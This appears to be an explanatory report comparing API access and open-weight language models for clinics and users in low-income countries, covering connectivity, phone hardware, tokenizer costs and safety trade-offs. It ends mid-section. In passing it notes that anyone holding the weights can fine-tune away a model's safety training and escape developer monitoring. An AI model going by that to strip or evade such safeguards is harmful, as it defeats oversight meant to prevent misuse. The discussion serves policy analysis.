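# API access versus open weights for low-income countries: reach and safety

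## Ways of getting a model to its users

A developer of an AI language model can let people use it in two broad ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, or publish the model as a file that anyone may download, run and change. In a poor country, the choice affects what a service costs, whether it works when the network fails, and who can switch it off. It also affects safety, because a company that publishes the file mostly loses the ability to watch for misuse.

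Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes a five-day trial of EaseHealth, a phone app that helps with diagnosis and warning signs, by health workers at 15 facilities in Luweero District, Uganda. One midwife consulted the app during a complicated four-hour delivery, and it flagged a risk of eclampsia, a condition that causes seizures in pregnancy. The midwife ran the checks and ruled it out, and the mother delivered safely. The app worked throughout without an internet connection. Google makes the model inside the app, so its account should be read with some caution. Five days and some 87 assessments are too few to show that the app improves care, but they do show what a clinic might want from an assistant. The midwife's question could also have reached a model by three other routes.

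### What happens to the question

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The model in EaseHealth has about four billion weights. The program splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, uses the weights to calculate which token should come next, and repeats that step until the answer is complete. Somebody has to pay for the computer that does this work, called inference, and commercial services usually charge by the token. *Open Models, Digital Sovereignty, and the Future of AI* (2026), an explainer from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), compares this way of charging to a taxi meter.

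Training sets a model's weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it can be cheap. In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) describe a diagnosis assistant from Soroti University in eastern Uganda. They fine-tuned a three-billion-weight model from the Qwen family, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, on 27,000 clinical examples in under two hours on one rented processor. Safety training uses the same kind of process to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can remove those effects with further training.

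An API (application programming interface) lets software, such as a clinic's app, send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for download, with or without the training data and code.

### Four routes to an answer

| Route | Where the weights sit | Who can see the question | Who can change or stop the service | What the clinic needs |
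|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's app or API | The provider's data centre | The provider | The provider | A connection, an account, a way to pay |
| Hosted open-weight model | A hosting company's data centre | The host | The host, though other hosts may offer the same model | A connection, an account, a way to pay |
| Open-weight model on a local server | A computer in the clinic, a hospital or a ministry | Whoever runs the server | Whoever runs the server | A computer, power, someone to maintain it |
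| Open-weight model on a phone | The health worker's phone | Whoever holds the phone | The phone's owner, and the app's maker when the phone is online | A phone with enough memory, one large download |

A provider's API requires the least equipment at the clinic because the model runs in a distant data centre. Even an old phone can reach the strongest models on the market, and it need not be a smartphone. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a toll-free number that rural health workers call to ask language models about diagnosis and treatment. Governments and donors are also working with closed-model companies. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have launched Horizon 1000, a $50 million health initiative, in Rwanda.

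In exchange, API users accept the provider's terms. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include questions and answers. Customers need the company's approval to have that content left out. A provider can also shut down a product that others have built on, as OpenAI did with its video generation API on September 24, 2026.

With a hosted open-weight model, the midwife's question still travels to a data centre, but one owned by a company other than the model's developer. Together AI hosts DeepSeek's models in North America and says that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, receives none of the requests. DigitalOcean promises its customers the same and contrasts this with DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek's data policies apply. The developer, which knows most about how the model might go wrong, therefore does not see how people use it through these hosts.

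Whether anyone else monitors requests depends on the host. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, sorts the hosts into those that routinely store nothing, those that may store requests only to prevent abuse, and those that keep data for other periods and may train on it. Together AI turns prompt storage off for new organisations and adds no instructions or filters to the models it hosts. A host that stores nothing can still run automatic checks as requests pass through, but it will have little to examine if someone later reports a crime, so its privacy may appeal to fraudsters as well as clinics.

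Hosts also differ in the service they provide for the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined 29 hosting services in late 2025 and found 23 offering each of two DeepSeek models. Listed prices were usually similar, but speed, reliability and the length of text a host would accept varied considerably. With this many hosts, the clinic can switch if one closes or raises its prices, but it cannot easily tell whether the new host is running the model properly. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, call auditing these services an open problem. Their method sends the same prompt many times and measures how far the spread of answers departs from a reference, which would be hard for a clinic to do.

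A local server can be as small as a laptop. Aletheia, a diagnostic assistant, runs on one with 8 GB of memory and no graphics processor. Staff download a 1.93 GB file once, then use the assistant through a web page served by the laptop. Each step of a diagnosis takes 40 to 60 seconds. After the download, the software never opens an outside connection, so patient details stay in the building and no foreign company can withdraw the tool. It also means that if the model gives bad advice about a disease, its makers have no way to learn of it or send a correction. Walusimbi and colleagues deliberately left out updates and usage reports because a clinic without a reliable connection could not depend on them.

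Such a laptop can still have safeguards. Aletheia checks the clinician's text before the model starts and refuses requests for drug doses, where a wrong number could kill. The check sorted all 21 test questions correctly. It helps protect against a tired clinician trusting a small model too much, but a person who controls the laptop could remove it. The quality of the advice remains unclear. The model ranked the right diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases, but those cases came from the same templates as most of the training data.

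A ministry or large hospital could run a bigger model for many clinics. The clinics would then need a network connection again, and the host could read their questions. The host would also have to handle security, maintenance and upgrades, and UNDP warns that finding people to do this work is often harder than getting the technology.

Some models can run on a phone, without even a laptop. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) tested a maternal-health assistant in Nigeria that answered offline on an Android phone with 6 GB of memory, with a median wait of 14.3 seconds. The team built it to work offline because even a phone within network coverage can fail to reach a remote service reliably. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a similar tool for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, which draws on 87 medical guidelines stored on the phone. A planned field test could not go ahead,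 so nobody yet knows how it performs in real clinics. Memory is the main obstacle. EaseHealth needed a phone with 8 GB of memory to answer in about 40 seconds, and most of the health workers' own phones had too little to run it.

### Why "open or closed" is too coarse

People usually describe the choice as one between two kinds of model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes a race between closed models, which users reach through their developers' servers, and open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the debate for developing countries in much the same way. This division is the right one for some purposes. Munga's example is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer could build it on Alibaba's Qwen and then turn to Google's Gemma for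 newer work because both have open weights. The developer chose Gemma partly because it needs less computing power and fits on phones.

Whether a developer has published a model's weights is a separate matter from whether the model runs near its user, but the phrase "open or closed" combines the two. A hosted open-weight model runs remotely, so it fails just as a closed API does when a clinic loses its connection. Open weights therefore work offline only when the model runs on a local server or a phone. The claim that API access comes with monitoring is most reliable for the developer's own API. For a hosted open-weight model, monitoring depends on the host. People arguing about this subject often compare the benefits of one route with the risks of another.

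### What counts as a low-income setting

The World Bank defines low-income economies by income per person. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the limit for the year to June 2027 as a gross national income of $1,175 per person in 2025. Lower-middle-income economies range from there to $4,635. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) puts 11% of 218 economies in the lowest group, which includes Uganda and Rwanda. Much of the research on AI in poor places comes from lower-middle-income countries such as Nigeria, Tanzania, Kenya, Ghana and India.

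A country's official income group is a poor guide to whether its clinics can use an API. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per head without improving any clinic's internet connection. Here, "low-income setting" therefore means a country, region or service where income, connection, electricity or equipment limits the use of AI. A village health post in India can qualify, and a private hospital in Kampala may not. Many places qualify on connection alone, since only about a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet, according to CSIS. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

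### Where the debate began

Before ChatGPT was released, Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should let people use a model through a controlled service without handing over the model itself. Such a service needs rules on who may use the model and for what, and a way to stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those rules. Publishing only part of a system does not give developers this control. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT but held back the code that produced its text, because they worried about offensive replies. The chatbot was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a complete working system. A developer that runs the service can block one user, or withdraw one ability that proves dangerous, and leave the rest in place.

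Shevlane considered models that run on the user's own hardware. Developers could encrypt the weights or require a licence key, but Shevlane called this "an uphill struggle" and expected it mainly where a cloud service was impossible, as in a self-driving car, which cannot rely on always having a strong connection. Many rural clinics also lack a reliable connection, so the case for structured access is weakest in some of the places that most need help.

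Shevlane also answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developers. Shevlane argued that downloading a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments could regulate developers' decisions about access. This is a fair reply for citizens of the country that does the regulating, but a Ugandan midwife who uses a model regulated by the United States has no vote there.

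In October 2023, US President Biden ordered a review of models with open weights. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in 2024. The agency looked at marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. It acknowledged that, under this plan, proof of danger might arrive only after developers had released a dangerous model.

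The report supports open weights less strongly than people sometimes claim when they cite it. It is also less relevant to clinics than it may seem, because the order's definition of a dual-use model left out models with fewer than ten billion weights, and the models in EaseHealth, Aletheia and MAM-AI are all smaller than that. Much of the safety argument concerns models too large to run on a health worker's phone.

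### Five tests

Whether API access can serve low-income settings as well as open weights can then be put as five tests for any route.

1. Is it affordable, counting equipment, data and staff as well as the price per token?
2. Is it usable with a poor connection, or with none for days?
3. Is it adaptable to local languages, guidelines and ways of working?
4. Is it hard to cut off, whether by a company, a foreign government or an unpaid bill?
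5. Is it protected against misuse, both by its own users and by strangers who obtain the same model?

The fifth test conflicts with the two before it. Fine-tuning can teach a model Luganda, but it can also remove the model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what developers lose once people download the weights, including the power to monitor use, revoke access and update safeguards. But access that nobody can revoke is the main attraction for a clinic that fears losing its assistant.

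## Running models with weak connections and cheap devices

Most people in poor countries who don't use the internet already live within reach of a mobile network, so most of them live outside the places where a model that runs offline would seem most useful. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. A lack of network coverage explains only a small part of that difference.

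### Who is connected, and with what

The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, divides people without mobile internet into two groups (*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*, 2025). People in the coverage gap live beyond the reach of a 3G or faster network, and people in the usage gap live within reach of one but do not use it. *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026) gives the newest African figures, for the end of 2025. 4G networks covered 83% of the population, but only 28% used mobile internet on a device of their own. The usage gap was 64% and the coverage gap 8%. In Eastern Africa, 5% of people lacked coverage, while 72% had coverage but did not use mobile internet. Central Africa was the exception, with a coverage gap of 24%.

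About 70% of Africans in the usage gap own no mobile device, and ITU puts phone ownership in low-income countries at 57% of people aged ten and over. Smartphones are rarer. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* puts smartphone ownership in Africa at 24% of the population in 2024, against 56% worldwide. People without a device can't use an offline model or an API on their own, and are more likely to encounter AI through a relative's or health worker's phone. GSMA counts 710 million people worldwide who go online only on a device that is not mainly theirs.

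A clinic needs only one connected device for all its patients, so figures about individuals are a poor guide to its connectivity. The clinic's chance of having 4G nearby is probably closer to 83% than to 28%, although the places still without coverage are mostly rural and poor. Coverage figures also don't measure how reliable the signal is from day to day.

Connections in low-income countries are slower, and people use them less. Among Africans who use mobile internet, 48% have a 3G smartphone or a feature phone (a basic phone with a few internet functions). In low-income countries, 5G reaches 4% of people, and the average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 GB of data a month, about a sixth of the figure in high-income countries. A written question and answer need only a few kilobytes, so a text API works easily at this level of use. Downloading the 1.93 GB file for Aletheia, the Ugandan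 diagnosis assistant, would use more than half of an average month's data, though the clinic needs to do this only once.

Electricity supply is also a problem. The World Health Organization and its partners estimated in 2023 that half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had unreliable power and that more than one in ten had none. A power cut can disable both the clinic's router and the nearest mobile mast, making an API unreachable even from a fully charged phone. A model stored on that phone keeps working until the battery runs out.

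### Where the seconds go

The time between asking a question and having the whole answer is the sum of four parts:

response time = network round trip + wait for a free processor + (prompt tokens ÷ reading speed) + (answer tokens ÷ writing speed)

A model on the user's own phone skips the first two parts. The other two, reading the prompt and writing the reply, depend on the hardware differently. The model reads the prompt's tokens in parallel, so reading speed depends on how much arithmetic the processor can do at once. It writes one token at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so writing speed depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver them. A model with 2 GB of weights that writes 8 tokens a second has to read about 16 GB from memory every second.

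A 300-token answer, or a little over 200 English words, would take 5 seconds from a data centre that generates 60 tokens a second and 37.5 seconds on a phone that generates 8.

Real devices vary widely around that second figure. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) timed small models on four Android phones. In *Offline AI Modules*, Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami (2026) tested models for African languages on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Orin NX, which has a graphics processor. *From Data to Device* (2026) gives writing speeds for a model with 2.7 billion weights on several phone chips. The table converts these measured speeds into waiting times for a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer.

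| Device | Weights in the model | Time to read 500 tokens | Time to write 300 tokens | Speeds from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 15, a flagship phone | 0.6 billion | 1.6 seconds | 4.2 seconds | Li and colleagues |
| Redmi 9A, a budget phone with 4 GB of memory | 0.6 billion | 2.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes | Li and colleagues |
| Phone with a mid-range Snapdragon 7s Gen 3 chip | 2.7 billion | no figure | 68 seconds | *From Data to Device* |
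| Raspberry Pi 5 | 5 billion, 2 billion of them effective | 16 seconds | 40 seconds | Afariogun and colleagues |
| Jetson Orin NX | 5 billion, 2 billion of them effective | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds | Afariogun and colleagues |

On the flagship phone, a very small model finishes sooner than the data centre in the example. On the Redmi 9A, the same model writes 42 times more slowly than on the flagship. A different inference program writes 3.4 times faster on the Redmi, which cuts the time for the 300 tokens to about 52 seconds. But settings that speed up one phone can slow down another. With one popular program, using the graphics processor made reading 5.4 times faster on the OnePlus 15 and 7.4 times slower on the older OnePlus 8 Pro. The program could not use the Redmi's graphics processor at all. An app maker whose users carry many kinds of old phone therefore has a lot of testing to do.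 Li and colleagues tried 364 combinations of phone, model and software, of which 76 did not run, and 41 of those failures could not have been predicted from specifications.

The time a model takes to read its prompt is easy to overlook because benchmarks often use short prompts. Afariogun and colleagues report that the Raspberry Pi begins to answer after about two seconds. At its measured reading speed, it can read 64 tokens in that time, which might be a short question with no background. A medical assistant that looks up a guideline and adds 1,000 tokens of it to the prompt would keep the user waiting 32 seconds for the first word. To reduce the wait, developers can shorten the standing instructions, look up less text, or save the model's work on the part of the prompt that never changes. Afariogun and colleagues' design for the Pi limits a conversation to between 256 and 512 tokens in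 total, which leaves little space for a guideline.

The distance to the data centre hardly matters to a person sending written questions through an API. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal can go 10,000 kilometres and back in a tenth of a second. A congested mobile network may add several tenths more. These delays are small compared with the five seconds a model might take to write an answer. A data centre in Kampala would therefore save a Ugandan user very little time, though there may be other good reasons to build one.

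Outages matter far more. In the worked example, the data centre finishes 32.5 seconds before the phone. Suppose a user who asks during an outage waits half an hour, on average, for the connection to return. If only 1.8% of questions fall in an outage, they add about 32 seconds to the API's average wait (1.8% of 1,800 seconds), making it about as long as the phone's. For many rural clinics, a connection that works 98% of the time would be good.

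Delays matter more for urgent work. A midwife can use an answer that takes 37 seconds, but perhaps not one that takes half an hour, while a teacher preparing tomorrow's lesson can use either. Whether a service needs a local model depends on how often the connection fails when someone has an urgent question, which national coverage statistics do not measure. An app can also send questions to a large remote model when it has a signal and use a small model on the device when it does not.

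### What fits in memory

A simple rule gives the space that a model's weights, also called parameters, take up:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 GB. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a step called quantization, reduces this to 2 GB. In practice, "4-bit" files are somewhat larger because they keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. The format that Afariogun and colleagues recommend averages about 4.85 bits per weight, so a model with 3 billion parameters takes about 1.9 GB instead of the 1.5 GB it would take at exactly 4 bits.

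Rounding can have little effect on accuracy. In one test, three models sorted 400 news articles in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba into four topics. The best model scored 89.2% in the compressed format and 88.8% at full precision, and none of the three got significantly worse. Sorting news by topic is an easy task, though, and the method of rounding matters. Li and colleagues compressed the same model in two ways, both labelled 4-bit. On a harder test with 151 categories, it scored 0.538 out of 1 with one method and 0.351 with the other.

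Besides the weights, a phone needs memory for the model to keep track of the conversation so far, and for Android and other apps. On a Galaxy S23, one inference program that used the graphics processor typically took up 2.8 times as much memory as the size of the model's file, partly because it kept a second copy of the weights. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), a developer's account of putting small models into an Android word game, gives rough requirements for a phone's total memory. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and a 614 MB file needs at least 2 GB. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, with a file of about 2.6 GB, needs 8 GB, and the larger E4B needs 12 GB.

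Because of those requirements, most cheap phones can run only the smallest models. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of language models for the Global South, gives 6 to 12 GB as typical phone memory, but most people in low-income settings have phones with less. TechCabal's *In 2025, four in five smartphones sold in Africa cost under $200* (2026) reports that phones below that price made up 81% of the year's shipments to the continent. Counterpoint Research's *40 dollar smartphone for Africa greenfield opportunity or high barrier* found that about 76% of phones selling for around $40 in 2025 had 4 GB of memory, and that very few people bought phones at that price.

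Data centres for AI have driven up the price of memory chips, which is making it harder to run AI on poor people's phones. Cheap phones may soon have less memory. According to GSMA, memory prices more than doubled in the two quarters to early 2026, then rose another 80% to 90% in the second quarter. Counterpoint expects that a manufacturer would have to cut memory and storage to make a $40 phone today. Cyprus Mail's *Africa's smartphone market suffers first decline in three years* (2026) describes a sharp fall in demand for the cheapest smartphones.

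Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the other end of the scale, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 TB, not counting working memory. That is as much memory as 350 phones with 4 GB each, or eighteen data-centre processors with 80 GB each. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which processes each token with only some of the weights. This reduces the arithmetic, but the computer still has to store all the weights because any of them may be needed for the next token.

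Small open models can work offline on a phone or laptop, but the strongest ones cannot. A clinic that wants the quality of Kimi K3 has to reach it over a network, even if its own ministry runs the model. No single model currently offers a rural clinic both top performance and offline use, though advocates of open weights sometimes claim both.

### What a phone-sized model can do

Small models can do very well at narrow tasks they are trained for. Li and colleagues built a system that trains a small model for a specific task and phone, and compared the resulting models with two much larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, on ten tasks. On fresh test data, the small models won five tasks and tied three. The margins were widest on tasks where answers must follow a strict format. In a test of picking out biomedical terms from text, a 517 MB model scored 0.828 and Claude scored 0.652.

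The same small model had scored zero on that task before training. Its win is less surprising given that each small model learned from thousands of examples, while the large ones saw five in the prompt and had their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The result suggests that a small model could help a health service turn nurses' notes into tidy records, but it is little evidence that the model could advise nurses. Both large models still did better on function calling, where a model has to choose the right software command and fill in the details. The best small model had 4 billion parameters for six of the ten tasks, and for five of those six its file took up 4.1 GB, more than the whole memory of a budget phone.

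The offline models also needed a data centre during development. Claude Sonnet 5, called through its API, directed the search for each model, and a model with 35 billion parameters wrote extra training examples. A group in Kampala with a good connection could do this work once, then carry the finished file to clinics without one. The project would use the API to build the model, and the clinics would run it offline.

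Small models quickly become unreliable outside a single well-defined task. Oliveira first wanted a model on the phone to invent complete puzzles for the word game, each with a word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints. The models broke the required format, miscounted letters, switched to English when told to write in another language, and got worse after a few rounds in one session. Five days later, the game took its words from a fixed list and the model wrote three short hints, with ready-made text as a fallback. This is one developer's experience with one game, and a different team might have got more out of the same models. But a missed instruction could be fatal if a model were giving a drug dose.

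Speech recognition takes less computing power, because useful models can be much smaller. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes software for reading practice in Mali that recognises speech offline, which its developers timed on Tecno Camon 40 phones. On the Raspberry Pi, a speech model with 94 million parameters took about three seconds to transcribe an Amharic sentence. A version with 600 million parameters took fifteen seconds and got slightly more words right. The Pi's writing speed of 7.5 tokens a second also matters less in a spoken conversation, because a device can start reading an answer aloud before the model finishes writing it.

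Battery use looks manageable for occasional questions. In one test on a Galaxy S23, Li and colleagues set a limit of 90 joules per request, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters summarised phone calls within that limit. The S23's battery holds enough energy for roughly 600 such requests. However, they tested cool phones with nothing else running, and a larger model or a longer answer would use more energy. *Multilinguality at the Edge* warns that sustained use can drain a battery quickly, which matters to a health worker who can charge a phone only in town.

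A shared machine needs a bigger battery. The Raspberry Pi drew about 10 watts while transcribing speech, so a 50 watt-hour battery, about the size of a laptop's, would run it for around five hours. The Jetson answers much faster but drew 20 to 24 watts when running language models, so the same battery would last a little over two hours. For a clinic with frequent power cuts, the slower Raspberry Pi may be the better choice.

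### Reaching the phones people already have

An API can serve a phone that could never run a model, because the phone only has to send the question and receive the answer. A text-message service rents a phone number and connects it to a server. When a message arrives, the server passes it to a model's API, then texts the answer back. Voice services also use software to turn the caller's speech into text for the model and read the answer aloud, as on the toll-free line for rural health workers that PATH is testing in Nigeria. Neither method requires a smartphone, an app or a data plan.

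Text messages and calls also work over older 2G networks. GSMA does not count 2G as mobile broadband, so text and voice services can reach some of the people it counts as lacking coverage. Someone with a basic phone and a weak signal may find a closed model behind an API easier to reach than any open model that runs locally.

But one text message holds only 160 characters of the basic Latin alphabet, or 70 if it contains a character from outside the standard set, such as a letter in Amharic script or a dotted vowel in Yoruba. Phones can join several messages into a longer text, but each message then holds slightly fewer characters. An answer of 1,200 characters, about as long as the 300-token answer above, would take eight messages in plain English and eighteen in Amharic script. Developers therefore tell the model to be brief, and a brief answer may leave out an important warning. Patients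 also cannot text a photograph of a rash, and texts do not help people who cannot read.

Voice calls remove the need to read but depend on speech recognition, which works badly in many languages. Afariogun and colleagues tested two speech recognition models on recordings in two Ethiopian languages. The models got 23% to 29% of words wrong in Amharic and 70% to 76% in Oromo, and the error rates were similar on a faster computer. A larger commercial model might do better, but any speech model that misses most of the words will give the language model a garbled question, wherever it runs. A phone line can make recognition worse because it cuts off some of the sound.

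Delays are also harder to tolerate on a call. A texter can put the phone down and wait, but a caller who hears ten seconds of silence may assume the line has dropped. If it does drop, the rest of the answer is lost, whereas the network will hold a text message until the phone is back in range. A spoken answer of 200 words takes well over a minute to play, and the caller cannot skim it.

WhatsApp avoids several of these problems. It carries long texts, photographs and recorded voice messages, and it holds a message until the connection returns. A health worker can record a question in a village with no signal and get the answer once they are back in range, which suits questions that can wait a few hours. But WhatsApp normally needs a smartphone and a data connection, which leaves out most of the people described at the start of this section. Any service that runs on it must also follow terms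 set by its owner, Meta.

Shared phones create privacy risks on all these routes. An answer about contraception or HIV may stay in the message history of a phone that belongs to a husband or neighbour. The mobile operator can also read ordinary text messages. A voice call leaves no written answer on the phone, but the number still appears in the call log.

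## What each way of getting access costs

A network of clinics that sends 100,000 written questions a month to a cheap closed model pays about $28 for answers in English. One of the strongest models would cost $2,240 for the same work. A rented server with an open model would cost around $2,000 and sit idle for most of the month. The language people write in can multiply either API bill.

### What goes into an API bill

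Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for the tokens it writes. The bill for a month, C, is:

C = N × r × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out)

N is the number of requests. T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens in an English question and answer, and p_in and p_out are the prices per input and output token. The ratio r is the number of tokens a language needs to express what one token expresses in English.

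*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) assumes that a customer-support chat in India uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens, which is a reasonable guess for a clinic too. At that rate, 100,000 requests use 80 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the requests would cost 80 × $8 plus 40 × $40, or $2,240. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for its rival model.

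The answers make up 71% of that bill though they are half as long as the questions, so a developer saves more by shortening answers than by shortening questions. Many current models also reason in text before they reply, and providers bill this text as output even if the user never sees it. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per request would add $4,000 to the Astra bill.

A medical assistant usually sends standing instructions, and perhaps part of a guideline, with every question. If these are in English, r does not apply to them. Providers give a large discount for text that a model has recently processed. Sending 3,000 tokens of standing text with each request would cost $2,400 a month at Astra's full price, or $120 plus a storage charge at the discounted price. A clinic that asks few questions a day gets the discount less often, because the stored text expires between questions.

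### Why some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually start with single bytes, the smallest units in which computers store text. They find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, join it into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, which GPT-4o and GPT-5 use, has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If most of the text is English, common English words become single tokens, while Amharic words stay in small pieces. An Amharic letter is three bytes long, so in the worst case it becomes three tokens.

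Languages written in Latin script can have the same problem. Yoruba marks tone with accents that are rare in English text. Mizo, a language of northeast India with little text online, needs 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tested.

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that Petrov and colleagues found differences of up to 15 times. Ahia and colleagues then showed, across 22 languages, that these differences led to unequal API bills. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap considerably for some languages. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counts tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in hundreds of languages. The table gives r for seven of them.

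| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.84 | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.15 | 2.85 | 2.86 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 4.49 | 4.24 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 7.69 | 3.83 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 2.97 | 5.15 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 | 2.09 | 5.32 |

Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but other counts mostly agree with Câmara's. On a different set of translated sentences, Arimbur and colleagues got 1.57 for Hindi and 1.72 for Bengali with OpenAI's newer tokenizer. The figure for Yoruba seems to depend more on the text. Câmara notes that Roy, Roy and Patel got 2.37 using programming lessons.

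Some published figures, such as Somide's, compare tokens per word, but a word carries more meaning in some languages than in others. With OpenAI's newer tokenizer, Zulu needs 2.26 times as many tokens per word as English, but only 1.62 times as many for the same text. Hausa needs 1.35 times as many per word and 2.15 times as many for the same text. Providers bill for the whole text, so the formula needs the same-text figure.

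For Hindi and Bengali, the open Qwen 2.5 tokenizer needs about three times as many tokens as OpenAI's. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, argue that learners who go offline to avoid API costs therefore face a trade-off. On a phone, the extra tokens take more time and use more battery. With Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, an answer that takes 37.5 seconds to generate in English would take nearly two and a half minutes in Amharic.

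But this isn't a general weakness of open models. Somide compared eleven tokenizers on 19 African languages and found that Google's open Gemma 4 had the lowest average premium. For Amharic, Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as OpenAI's tokenizer, which implies a same-text r of roughly 2.3. Sarvam 105B, an Indian open-weight model, stays at or below 2.5 for all 25 Indian languages and scripts that Arimbur and colleagues measured. The number of tokens a language needs depends on how much of that language the designers included in the tokenizer's training text, whether or not they publish the model's weights.

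Buyers can measure r for their own text before committing to a provider. A company that keeps its tokenizer secret may still offer a way to count tokens. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), for example, used Anthropic's free token-counting service to measure Claude's tokenizer sentence by sentence.

### When a server pays for itself

Someone who runs a model on their own server pays a fixed monthly cost, F:

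F = purchase price ÷ months of use + power + staff

For a rented server, the rent replaces the purchase price and usually the power. Until the machine is full, F hardly changes with the number of questions. An API works the other way round, with no fixed cost and a small charge for each request. The server becomes cheaper at the volume where the API bill reaches F. Setting C equal to F and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

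N* = F ÷ [r × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out)]

The part in square brackets is the API's cost per request.

Suppose the clinics rent a server with one data-centre processor at $2 an hour, which is $1,460 for a month of about 730 hours. Adding $500 for part of an engineer's time brings F to $1,960. For the phone route, suppose 500 health workers each ask 200 questions a month. Each needs a phone with enough memory for a model, which costs $80 more than the one they would otherwise carry. Spread over three years, the extra cost is $1,111 a month, and supporting the phones takes another $500 a month of staff time. These figures are round assumptions that readers can replace with local ones. The API prices are list prices.

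| Route | Price per million tokens, in / out | English | Hausa | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier API: GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $2,240 | $4,816 | $15,142 |
| Cheap closed model: GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $28 | $60 | $189 |
| Hosted open-weight model: Gemma 4 | $0.39 / $0.97 | $70 | $168 | $159 |
| Hosted open-weight model: Llama 4 | $0.11 / $0.34 | $22 | $54 | $63 |
| Rented server with an open-weight model | none | $1,960 | $1,960 | $1,960 |
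| Open-weight model on 500 phones | none | $1,611 | $1,611 | $1,611 |

The Luna prices are OpenAI's standard rates. Somide recorded the hosted prices in June 2026, and they may have changed since. The Hausa and Amharic figures for OpenAI's models assume that GPT-6 splits text the way GPT-5 does. Those for Gemma and Llama are approximate because they combine Câmara's same-text ratios with Somide's comparison of tokenizers. At the November prices that Arimbur and colleagues collected, using V4.1-Flash through DeepSeek's own API would cost $72 in English at busy times and half that at quiet times.

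For requests in English, the rented server breaks even at 87,500 requests a month against Astra, 2.8 million against hosted Gemma 4 and 7 million against Luna. At 100,000 requests a month, the clinics would save a little by switching from Astra to the server, but they would be replacing one of the strongest models available with one small enough to fit on a single processor. If a small model is good enough for them, they can get one through an API for less than a tenth of the server's cost.

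The prices in the table don't account for whether the answers are right. A wrong answer about a dose could cost far more than the $2,212 a month saved by choosing Luna over Astra, and a service that needs Astra's quality gains nothing from Luna's lower price.

### Idle machines

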